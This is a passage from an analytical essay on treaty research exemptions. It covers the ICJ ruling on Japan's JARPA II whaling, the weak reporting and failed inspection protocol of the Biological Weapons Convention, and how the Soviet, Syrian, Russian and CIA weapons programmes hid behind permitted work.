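But Walløe's figure does not rebut the charge of working backwards, because it assumes a six-year study, and six years was one of the choices Australia said Japan had made to reach its number. Walløe also did not give the court his calculations. Under Abraham's test, an applicant could choose assumptions that require a large catch, and a reviewer would have to accept the result unless the assumptions were absurd.

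### Research that is not "for purposes of" research

Yusuf (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, found it paradoxical that the court could call JARPA II scientific research and then rule that its permits were not for purposes of scientific research. The programme is unlikely to have become research unintentionally. Yusuf also doubted that anyone could identify activities carried out for the purpose of something they could not define.

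The paradox disappears if "for purposes of" describes the killing rather than the programme as a whole. Suppose a hospital runs a drug trial with 30 patients and uses its research licence to import enough of the drug for 3,000. The trial is real research, but most of the drug is not for the trial, and an inspector can see this without a general definition of research.

The comparison also exposes a gap in the ruling. The inspector knows that the trial has 30 patients, but the court never said how many minkes JARPA II needed, so the next applicant had no figure to work from. Yusuf complained that the judges had called the samples larger than was reasonable without saying what a reasonable sample would be. It is also not obvious why all the permits had to fail if only part of the catch was excessive. The best answer is probably that Japan had not offered a smaller number that it could defend,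 and the judges could not invent one because they had promised not to do the scientists' work.

Yusuf's other main objection was that the treaty does not mention the reasonableness of a programme's design. He thought the judges should instead have checked whether Japan had complied with Article VIII, with the rule on submitting plans, and with the commission's guidelines. The convention does not list the seven elements, but Annex P, the version of the guidelines in force by the time of the ruling, covers several of them, including the reasons for not relying on non-lethal methods. Yusuf answered that JARPA II's scientists used such methods, including sighting surveys and skin samples, but this does not explain why the remaining work requires killing 850 minkes a year.

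Yusuf also argued that the Scientific Committee had treated JARPA II as research. The Committee had recommended using the programme's data and had never advised Japan to withhold the permits, though it had given South Korea that advice in 1987. The data may well have been useful, but that does not show that the whales needed to be killed. The Committee's silence also proves little, because it customarily did not take sides when its members disagreed.

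### Would a better-written plan have passed?

Many of the court's criticisms concerned missing explanations, which a more careful author could have supplied. Others concerned the programme itself.

| Criticism | Could better writing have met it? |
|---|---|
| No reasons for the research periods and rates of change | Yes, if the scientists had good reasons |
| No end date or intermediate targets | Yes |
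| No study of non-lethal methods | Only if Japan had done the study, which might have supported a smaller catch |
| 50 fin and humpback whales where the calculation called for 131 | No; Japan would have had to change the samples or the aims |
| Ships that could not take a random sample of fin whales | No |
| Targets left unchanged while catches fell | No; Japan would have had to revise the programme as it went along |

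A shrewder plan might have left out the fin whales and humpbacks. It could have set the single aim of detecting a small change in the minke pregnancy rate within six years, argued that managers needed the answer quickly, and included a study concluding that skin samples would not be enough. Such a plan would have had a fair chance on paper, because the court had said that it would not judge the merit of a programme's aims or ask for the best possible design.

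The main weakness of the test is that it checks whether the means fit the aims, but the applicant can choose aims that require killing many whales. A treaty's drafters could fix this by having a scientific body decide whether the research question is important enough to justify the killing. The court thought judges should not make that decision, and it was probably right.

Even so, the shrewder plan would have been harder to justify and carry out. Without the ecosystem research, Japan would have had to explain why it needed twice as many minke whales as before to study much the same things. The judges also looked at what the whalers and scientists did after the plan was approved, so a programme that caught half its target and published little would still have been hard to defend. A government would have had to do a good deal of actual research to make its programme look scientific.

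Japan used the ruling partly as a guide for writing its next plan. A document by the Fisheries Agency of Japan lists some of the court's main criticisms alongside the measures Japan took in response. For example, Japan had examined whether scientists could determine a whale's age from DNA in a skin sample.

The whaling commission also adopted the court's test. In September 2014, according to Southern Fried Science's *Wailing about whaling*, it passed a New Zealand-led resolution instructing the Scientific Committee to determine whether a programme's design, including its sample sizes, was reasonable in relation to its aims. The Committee's scientists are better placed than judges to assess whether a twelve-year study with 87 whales a year would work as well as a six-year study with 663.

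## Reporting and checking defensive biology without inspectors

Japan's critics could read the plan for JARPA II, question its sample sizes and compare its targets with the catch. A government that wants to check another country's defensive biology has much less information. The Biological Weapons Convention has no scientific committee to review research programmes, and its main substitute for inspectors is a set of forms that the parties exchange once a year.

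### The yearly returns

At their 1986 review conference, the parties agreed to exchange information to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), the four original measures covered high-containment laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research and contacts between scientists. In 1991 the parties added questions about national biodefence programmes, past weapons programmes, relevant laws and vaccine factories. The measures have changed little since, apart from some simplification in 2011.

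The biodefence form matters most for a research exemption because it covers work that governments justify as protective. A state declares whether it has a biodefence programme anywhere under its control. If it does, it describes the whole programme and fills in a separate form for each facility that devotes a substantial share of its resources to biodefence. UNODA's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* contains the current questions.

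| What another government might want to know | What the state reports |
|---|---|
| Which agents does the laboratory work with? | The types of microbes and toxins it studies |
| How much of each does it have? | Nothing |
| What is the work for? | The programme's objectives and a brief description of each facility's work |
| How large is the effort? | Funding, staff numbers and laboratory floor area at each safety level |
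| Who else is involved? | The share of the money that goes to contractors and other outside facilities, and a summary of their work |
| Does anyone release germs or simulants outdoors? | Any outdoor studies of biological aerosols |
| What has the laboratory found? | Its publication policy and a list of the past year's public papers |

Under Article I of the convention, whether an agent is allowed depends on both its type and its quantity, but states report only the types. A state could give almost the same answers for a laboratory that keeps a few frozen vials of anthrax bacteria as for one that grows them by the hundred litres. States can also leave out a small biodefence project at a large institute, because the facility form covers only facilities that devote a substantial share of their resources to such work.

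The form also depends on the honesty of the government that fills it in, as the three undeclared American projects showed.

### Who files and who reads

Participation has been rising. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties had filed that year's return, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). More than two-fifths of the parties had still not filed five months after the April deadline.

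Daniel Feakes, who heads the four-person support unit, told delegates in August 2025 that 35 parties had never filed a return, down from 62 in 2020, and that 63 had filed every year since 2020 (transcript in United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). He credited much of the improvement to training and outreach, which depend on voluntary donations, and warned that filing could fall again if the donations stopped.

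A missing return is poor evidence of a hidden programme. Officials who prepare returns told the unit that they often lack the legal power to demand information from other ministries, or the time to collect it before the deadline. A country with no biodefence programme may therefore file nothing because its one official is overworked. Filing on time every year also doesn't rule out a secret weapons programme.

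Governments also decide whether the public may see their returns. They had restricted about 65% of the 102 returns received by mid-August 2025 to other treaty parties, leaving roughly 36 that scientists, journalists and campaigners could read. Campaigners can't use the restricted returns to press governments the way they have over retained land mines.

Even governments with access to the returns seem to make little use of them. In late 2024 the support unit surveyed about 60 of the national officials who handle the returns. Only 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' returns, 30% hardly looked at them and 29% never did. The survey did not cover intelligence analysts, who may read them more closely. The unit publishes only statistics about participation. At the same meeting Switzerland backed a proposal for the unit to compile what the returns contain. Iran wanted assurances that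 the unit would not draw on open sources, a restriction that would have made incomplete returns harder to notice.

In *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues attribute the limited value of the returns to this lack of analysis, low participation, restricted access and doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate. Officials also acknowledge the measures' limits. Feakes (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention*, called them the convention's only formal tool for promoting transparency, and in 2025 reminded delegates that they were not "a substitute for verification".

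The returns are useful even if nobody abroad reads them because, as CBW Events points out, the official who fills in the forms must find out what every ministry and agency is doing. Even a rich government can lose track of its own biodefence work, as the United States did in 1999 when the Pentagon built a small germ plant without telling the White House.

### Why germs are harder to count than chemicals

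Inspectors at a Schedule 1 chemical site can compare its records with its stock. This works because a shortfall in nerve agent remains unless someone makes more.

If an employee stole a milligram of bacteria from a culture, the bacteria would have to double about 20 times to become a kilogram, a millionfold increase. At one doubling an hour, this would take less than a day, though in practice it takes longer because someone has to feed the bacteria and move them into larger vessels. But the OTA, a research office that advised the US Congress, concluded that a state could make a militarily significant quantity within days, in a small facility. Meanwhile, the original laboratory could regrow its missing milligram overnight, and its records would balance.

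Counting ingredients doesn't help much either. Governments can track the particular precursors needed to make a nerve agent, but breweries and drug companies buy tonnes of many of the same nutrients that bacteria need. The equipment overlaps almost completely as well, so the OTA thought it could be extremely hard to tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant.

This weakens the case for adding a question about quantities to the yearly form. A state could truthfully report 2 grams of a bacterium on 31 December and have 2 kilograms a week later. It would be better to ask how large the laboratory's fermenters are, since their size limits how much it can grow at once and they are hard to hide from a visitor. A fixed limit like the one on reaction vessels for Schedule 1 chemicals would not suit vaccine factories, but if a defensive laboratory reported a 1,000-litre vessel, other governments would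 probably ask why it needed one.

Visitors could also check whether a site as a whole fits its stated purpose. A company that says it makes vaccine should have a licence, customers and a packaging line. These don't prove that nobody misuses the fermenters, but they make a false story harder to maintain.

### The inspection protocol

Governments spent most of the 1990s trying to add inspections to the convention. A group of government experts first studied 21 possible measures, from satellite monitoring to visits by inspectors. In its 1993 report, the group concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could help distinguish permitted from forbidden work. The parties set up an Ad Hoc Group in 1994 to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

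The *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (2000) shows what BWC negotiators had drafted by February 2000. The draft provided for compulsory declarations, investigations of suspected breaches and a new international organisation to run the system. It ran to nearly 300 pages, and square brackets marked wording still in dispute, including the headings for definitions, visits and production thresholds.

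The dispute extended to defensive programmes. An earlier draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group would have required states to declare "[all]" facilities taking part in biological defence and to submit either a "[detailed]" or a "[brief]" declaration for each site. A government could accept the principle of declaring its biodefence work and still keep most of it private, depending on which bracketed words stayed in the text.

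In the spring of 2001 the group's Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, proposed compromise wording for the whole protocol. The United States rejected it that July, less than two months before the *New York Times* disclosed the secret American projects. The United States argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

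The objections that visits are too weak to catch a cheat and that they could expose secrets are consistent if honest and dishonest governments behave differently. An honest government would declare its real laboratories and let visitors in, while a dishonest one would declare a harmless vaccine plant and make its weapons somewhere else. The honest government would then bear most of the risk of exposed secrets, and the visitors would learn little about the dishonest one.

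Supporters of inspection could reply that routine visits were not meant to find secret sites on their own. Dando and Whitby describe a traditional approach to arms control, also used in the Chemical Weapons Convention, that combines declarations with routine inspections and challenge inspections. Declarations commit a government to a detailed account, routine visits make it risky to lie about declared sites, and challenge inspections let inspectors into sites the government left out. A government that cheated might still escape detection, but it would have to keep staff, equipment and purchases out of its official record for years.

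The objection about secrets was partly a drafting problem. The 2000 text already proposed a right to protect commercial and national security information, though this was also in brackets. Inspectors can still work when equipment is covered, their routes through a building are restricted and sampling is limited. But each restriction also makes it easier for a cheat to hide things, so the negotiators could not have fully satisfied both American objections.

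The strongest part of the US case was its warning against trusting a clean inspection report too much. The case was much weaker as an argument for keeping the existing system, because the yearly returns were even less likely to reveal cheating. The US rejection left the convention with those returns, and the parties did not put verification back on their agenda until 2022.

### How far the technology explains the difference

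Governments accepted inspectors for chemical weapons, even though these weapons are also hard to distinguish from civilian products and the chemical industry has many trade secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) proposes a general explanation, based on two properties, of why arms control works for some dual-use technologies and fails for others.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, other governments need closer inspection to detect cheating. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is widely used, an inspector checking one weapon may also learn about other weapons or commercial products.

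| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | Warships. States can agree, but mostly rely on their own intelligence instead of inspectors. |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear and chemical technology, and biotechnology before 1953. States can agree if they accept close inspection. | Biotechnology since 1953, drones and cyber weapons. Inspection is both necessary and too revealing. |

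Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". They tested the theory on 24 military technologies and found almost no arms control agreements there.

The Chemical Weapons Convention fits the theory fairly well. Armed forces used chemical weapons for a narrow range of missions, so inspectors looking for them were unlikely to learn much about tanks or aircraft. The main worry was commercial, and chemical companies pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets.

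The Biological Weapons Convention is harder for the theory to explain, because governments agreed to it in 1972 even though the theory places biotechnology in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the convention still supports the theory because its verification problems left it badly flawed. This is reasonable, since governments agreed to the ban but not to checks on compliance. But it makes the theory hard to refute, because having no treaty and having a treaty with weak checks both count in its favour.

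The failed protocol is a better test of the theory. The American objections to it closely match the two problems the theory predicts, which are that inspectors would not see enough to catch a cheat and that they would see too much unrelated information.

But the theory does not fully explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological one does not. Vaynman and Volpe describe both kinds of weapon as niche tools of specialised military units, with civilian counterparts used throughout the economy. By that description, the two technologies are integrated to much the same degree. How well inspectors can measure each technology seems at least as important. They can check a chemical stock against a limit, but in biology they would have to judge whether a laboratory's work makes sense.

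Politics mattered as well. Several European governments with large drug industries were willing to accept the protocol, even though their companies also had secrets. Vaynman and Volpe allow for this by treating technology as one influence among several, so their theory does not rule out inspecting biology.

### Accusations that nobody can settle

Weak checking also harms governments that have done nothing wrong. In 2022, for example, Russia claimed that laboratories in Ukraine partly funded by the United States were working on weapons, which both countries denied. The laboratories dealt with human and animal diseases, and their American funding came from a programme that began as an effort to secure dangerous materials after the Soviet Union collapsed.

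Much of what Russia pointed to was real. The laboratories held pathogens and received money from the Pentagon. But a laboratory that diagnoses anthrax in cattle needs samples of anthrax, so these facts fit both accounts. The UN had no inspectors, so it could not report that anyone had checked the laboratories and found no evidence of weapons work.

A wrongly accused state has few ways to prove its innocence. It can publish its returns and invite foreign scientists to visit, and some parties have hosted such visits. But the visitors have no authority under the convention to clear the state, and an accuser can say that the host chose what to show them.

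The formal procedures don't make up for the lack of inspectors. Russia requested a meeting of the parties, but the meeting worked by consensus, so any finding needed the agreement of both the accuser and the accused. The next step is a complaint to the Security Council, where the United States and Russia can each veto an investigation.

Inspectors would probably not have persuaded Moscow, which was at war with Ukraine and had its own reasons to make the accusation. They also could not have proved that Ukraine had no other laboratories. But they would have given the other parties a neutral account of the sites Russia named, including which strains the staff kept and how they used them.

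Russia has since proposed a new form for reporting military biological work that states carry out in other countries, and it was still pressing for it in August 2026. The current reporting rules do have a gap, although the accusation behind the proposal was unsupported. States already have to report biodefence programmes under their control anywhere in the world. But a laboratory that Ukraine runs and the Pentagon helps to fund is not clearly under American control, so the United States could reasonably leave it out. The parties could require both the donor and the host to report such projects, as both governments must for transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals.

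Suspicion can do damage even when no hostile government spreads it. Some Boston residents feared that scientists would use the city's new high-containment laboratory for illegal weapons work. During the Cold War, Soviet officials believed that American biodefence was a cover for weapons, and this belief helped to keep their own secret programme going.

### The attempt to strengthen the convention

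The parties returned to verification in December 2022, when they set up a Working Group to strengthen the convention. The group can recommend legally binding measures, but only by consensus. It has 15 working days a year, in which it must also cover six other subjects, including scientific advice and aid to poorer countries.

In July 2025 the group's Brazilian chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, circulated a combined draft of its recommendations, which delegates worked through in August. They had hoped to finish at the December session, but it closed without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes an extra session in February 2026 as making modest progress.

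The August 2026 session started poorly, with some delegations refusing on the first day to confirm wording they had already accepted in private talks. But by the end of the week, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They had settled the whole section on confidence-building measures and most of the wording on what future talks about verification should cover.

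The percentage overstates how close delegates were to a deal. They can withdraw their acceptance of any paragraph if the whole report fails, and the remaining 6.5% included some of the hardest questions. The United States had queried the references to "legally-binding" verification. Governments also disagreed about sanctions, export controls and which decisions should require consensus. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding".

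The group's last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Even if the group succeeds, inspectors will not start visiting laboratories soon. On verification, the draft would mainly set up another working group to discuss possible arrangements. Governments would still have to negotiate those arrangements and decide whether to be bound by them.

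## Secret weapons programmes behind permitted work

A government can openly misuse a research exemption by claiming it for work that mainly serves another purpose. It can also run a genuine research programme as cover for a secret weapons programme, or hide its weapons without claiming any exemption for them.

Japan's second Antarctic whaling programme comes closest to open misuse, because Japan submitted the plan for review and reported its catches. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest example of cover, because much of it operated inside a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Syria combined cover with concealment by doing the scientific work at a state research centre and leaving weapons out of its declarations. Russia's Novichok nerve agents and a toxin stock kept by CIA officers were cases of concealment. The American threat-assessment projects of the 1990s are harder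 to classify, because officials hid them from other governments but argued that the treaty allowed them.

A scientific reviewer can catch open misuse by reading the research plan. If the stated work is a cover story, a visitor has to notice that the site is too big or too heavily guarded for that work. A government that hides its weapons programme entirely submits no plan and allows no visits, so outsiders depend largely on leaks, accidents and luck.

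### A weapons programme inside a drug enterprise

When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, its leaders had already decided to build a much larger germ weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. It also describes a top secret 1971 order to set up Biopreparat, the network of institutes that would do much of the research. A Guardian obituary of a Biopreparat scientist (2001) dates the network's creation to 1973.

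Officially, Biopreparat made drugs and vaccines. In 1974 the government issued another order to promote biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. This order gave the new institutes an ordinary reason to hire microbiologists and buy fermenters.

Some of the civilian work was real. The Federation of American Scientists says about half the staff developed weapons and the other half worked on cures and antidotes. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, officially worked on vaccines and crop protection. According to his Guardian obituary, he had expected to run a centre for basic research and realised the laboratory's purpose only after it was operating. A foreign visitor on a short tour would have been even less likely to find out.

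Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist and Politburo adviser who did most to win political support for the programme, may not have cared much about weapons. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon. Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine, but several former weapons scientists told him that Ovchinnikov mainly wanted influence and research money. If they were right, Ovchinnikov promoted weapons to get money for biology, in a programme that the military was hiding behind medical research.

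Estimates of the programme's size differ. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* gives Biopreparat a staff of 50,000 at 52 sites. FAS gives 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, including military ones. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover, which belonged to Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences, and the health and agriculture ministries. Some of the disagreement probably comes from whether the estimates include support staff and factories that would have made weapons only in wartime.

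The Soviet government classified its biological programme more highly than its nuclear weapons, because only the biological programme would break a treaty. The secrecy held even as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former senior Soviet planners and analysts about military strategy. According to Zilinskas, neither of the two volumes they produced contains the words "biology" or "biological".

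Security officers told the Soviet scientists that the United States was still making germ weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. He complained that the visit was superficial, and it did nothing to correct the security officers' claim.

### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

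In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and can infect people who eat meat from sick animals. But the city had a military biological laboratory, and American officials suspected that anthrax had escaped from it.

The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention in January 1984. According to Rissanen, many questions about the outbreak remained at the 1986 review conference. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented the meat story to American scientists. Some found it credible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons.

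Meselson later led the team that disproved it. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples showing that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. The team interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. The team published these findings in 1994, fifteen years after the deaths.

None of the evidence required access to the laboratory. Investigators with the victims' addresses and the weather records could have reached much the same conclusion in 1979 if the Soviet authorities had let them into the area. For those designing an exemption, prompt access to the surroundings of an accident may be more useful than a later visit to the building.

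The accident happened at a military site, so it revealed little about Biopreparat. Western governments had good reason to suspect a weapons programme after 1979, but they greatly underestimated its civilian half.

### The defector and the three-power visits

Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, in March according to Zilinskas or in October according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. According to FAS, Pasechnik revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated.

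The two governments raised the matter privately with Moscow. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The Soviet hosts described the work as defensive and restricted what the visitors could see, but the visitors left convinced that it was not defensive. That December a Soviet team that included Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, toured four sites in the United States. Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and later wrote that the tour had convinced him that the Americans no longer had an offensive programme.

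Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had already told President George H. W. Bush early in 1992 that the American accusations were correct, and had ordered an end to the offensive programme that April. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the anthrax deaths.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, starting with non-military sites and going on to military ones. American and British experts visited Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. Russian experts then inspected sites in the United States and Britain, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. But the three governments could not agree on terms for visiting military laboratories, and the visits stopped in 1994.

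The Russian military laboratories therefore stayed closed, although the 1979 leak had come from one of them. Starting with civilian sites was understandable, because governments find them easier to open. But it let Russia take part for over a year without revealing its most important secrets, and it made private Western companies put up with foreign inspectors for a bargain that the governments never completed.

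Russia later withdrew the admission as well. Zilinskas writes that under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have again described the Soviet programme as purely defensive. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Russia's official position is that no offensive Soviet programme existed.

### Novichok

Soviet chemists began developing Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and continued while Soviet diplomats were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which did not yet bind anyone. In 1992 one of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, described the programme in a Moscow newspaper. Russia arrested and prosecuted him for revealing state secrets, which suggested that there had been a secret to reveal, but dropped the case in 1994.

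After joining the convention in 1997, Russia declared almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons but no Novichoks, which the treaty's schedules did not list until the 2019 amendment. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. Less than six months later, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok in Salisbury. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence.

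In August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden identified a Novichok nerve agent, and the OPCW confirmed that he had been exposed to one. Some Novichoks had been added to Schedule 1 two months earlier, but this one had not, so only the general purpose criterion covered it.

Russia denies both attacks and says it never had a Novichok programme. After the Salisbury attack, it suggested that the agent could have come from a laboratory in another country, such as Britain or the Czech Republic. The Czech president then disclosed that a military institute had made a small amount of a related agent in 2017 and destroyed it after testing. Such protective work is lawful, but an accused government can point to it as another possible source. Complete production records would help a laboratory answer that charge.

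### Syria's research centre and its declarations

Syria's chemical weapons work centred on the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a state institute that officially did civilian research. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared 27 production facilities, and inspectors have verified that all of them were destroyed. Other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that Syria sent abroad.

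Inspectors soon found that the declaration was incomplete, and by 2021 Syria had amended it 17 times. Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020) describes a visit on which they discovered that remains of munitions and equipment were missing. Syria had agreed to keep them as evidence, but a military official had sent them to a smelter. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that the government later refused a visa to an OPCW inspector who had visited many times before.

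Laboratory samples were harder to explain away. In early 2024, the OPCW was questioning Syrian officials about samples its team had collected since 2019, which contained unexpected signs of possible undeclared research, production, storage or filling of weapons (OPCW, 2024). Inspectors could show that the official account was wrong but could not find the weapons.

In December 2024 rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad, and the new government promised to cooperate. Inspectors returned in March 2025 and within weeks had visited a dozen sites around Damascus, including important facilities of the research centre, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

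OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria's old declaration covered 26 locations, but that the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. If all of them were, Syria had declared only about one site in five, though the true share is probably higher because some of the suspected sites may turn out to be unrelated. Inspectors had visited more than 20 of the suspected sites by late May 2026 and thought at least four might have to be declared.

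That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta. The UN's disarmament chief called the findings "a momentous discovery" (UN News, 2026). The OPCW judged that Assad's government had tried unsuccessfully to mislead other countries about the scale of its programme, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The deception failed in that inspectors never accepted the declaration, but it kept these weapons hidden for more than twelve years.

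Problems remain even though Syria's government now cooperates with inspectors. In January 2026 inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014, 19 were still unresolved in May. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate, partly because Israeli air strikes had made the search harder. After Assad fell, Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites to keep the weapons out of other hands, but bombing also destroys evidence.

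In August 2026 the OPCW verified that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction it had verified since 2014, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, confirmed in November that the bombs came from undeclared stocks. Two days later, Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) reported the destruction of a first chemical missile.

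### The CIA's toxins

Officials can also hide a stock from their own government, as happened on a much smaller scale in the United States. In February 1970 President Nixon extended his ban on germ weapons to toxins. CIA officers nevertheless kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, mostly saxitoxin, and a few milligrams of cobra venom in a storeroom in Washington. This was enough to kill thousands of people.

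The CIA found the toxins in 1975, while congressional committees were investigating its past conduct. A Senate committee led by Frank Church disclosed the discovery that September. Richard Helms, the agency's former director, testified that he had ordered the toxins destroyed, but the committee found no written order. The Biological Weapons Convention had taken effect in March 1975, so the United States had held the toxins for some months as a party to the treaty.

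Inspectors would probably not have found them. Even under the later Chemical Weapons Convention, a small research laboratory may make several times this amount each year without declaring it. To check whether its agencies are obeying an order, a government needs an inventory from before the order and a signed record of what they destroyed.

### How long the secrets lasted

The durations in the table start from the year the relevant ban first applied. Several programmes began earlier. Counting the Soviet programme from the 1971 order, for example, would give 18 years instead of 14.

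| Programme | Start | Exposure | Years between | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA toxins | 1970 | 1975 | 5 | An inquiry |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1989 | 14 | A defector, ten years after an accident had raised suspicion |
| Iraqi biological weapons | 1991 | 1995 | 4 | UN inspectors |
| Russian Novichoks (Russia denies having any) | 1997 | 2018 | About 20 | An attack |
| Syria's undeclared chemical weapons | 2013 | 2017 | 4 | A sarin attack; inspectors found munitions in 2026 |

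Iraq is the best example of inspection helping to expose a secret weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors unusually strong powers there. They learned that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could have needed, and without a large drug industry, Iraq had few other plausible uses for it. Iraq had also passed off its main germ weapons plant as an animal feed factory. It admitted making biological weapons in July 1995 and revealed more after a senior official defected that August.

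The five secrets lasted about nine years on average, but this is a poor guide to how long secret programmes usually last, because the table omits those nobody has found. If four governments started secret programmes in 1990, outsiders might expose one after 5 years and another after 15, while the other two were still secret in 2026. A table of known cases would then give an average of 10 years, but the average for all four would already be 23 years and still rising.

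The last column is also biased. Attacks can expose only governments that use their weapons, so a state that keeps them for a future war may never appear. A programme with tens of thousands of employees also has more potential defectors than one with a dozen chemists. Even so, nobody of Pasechnik's rank left the Soviet programme in the first 14 years after the ban took effect.

The table also leaves out false alarms, so it can't show how often suspicions are right. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming that it had rebuilt its chemical and biological weapons programmes, but investigators found no new stocks.

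The cases suggest that people inside a programme are a valuable source of information. Pasechnik revealed facts that years of spying had missed, and Mirzayanov described the Novichoks about 25 years before the Salisbury attack. But Pasechnik had to leave the country, and Mirzayanov went to prison for a time. Neither weapons treaty protects people who report their own government.

### Current accusations

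The US State Department (2025) concluded that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme. It said Russia had absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and was renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that had once worked on viruses as weapons. In its yearly returns on biodefence work, Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" and has never mentioned any of its military sites.

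The returns are strong evidence that Russia is hiding something, because they should list military laboratories that do defensive work. The renovations are weaker evidence, since a defensive laboratory also needs modern buildings. The public version of the report gives little other evidence for its finding that the current programme is offensive. Russia denies the charge.

In October 2026 the United States formally asked Moscow for information about a suspected plague case, according to *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (Knox, 2026). A worker from a plague research centre in Siberia had died. *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Washington considered Russia's silence contrary to its international health obligations. The complaint was about disease reporting, not weapons,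 and a plague centre has an obvious medical purpose. But after Sverdlovsk, other governments have reason to want the details quickly.

The State Department also found North Korea in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it was more cautious about Iran. It believes Iran still intends to research biological agents for offensive purposes and could turn its medical and defensive research to weapons if its leaders gave the order. However, it does not know whether they have told anyone to keep that option open, and it admits it has difficulty telling Iran's permitted work from forbidden work. Any country with a developed drug industry has the same ability, so the ability alone proves little. Iran has said in past returns that it has no biodefence programme and has done only some defensive studies. It has filed only two returns since 2011, both incomplete.

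In 2024, China's military continued research on microbes and toxins with possible military uses, according to State Department findings reported by The Washington Times (2025). China, Iran and North Korea all deny having biological weapons programmes.

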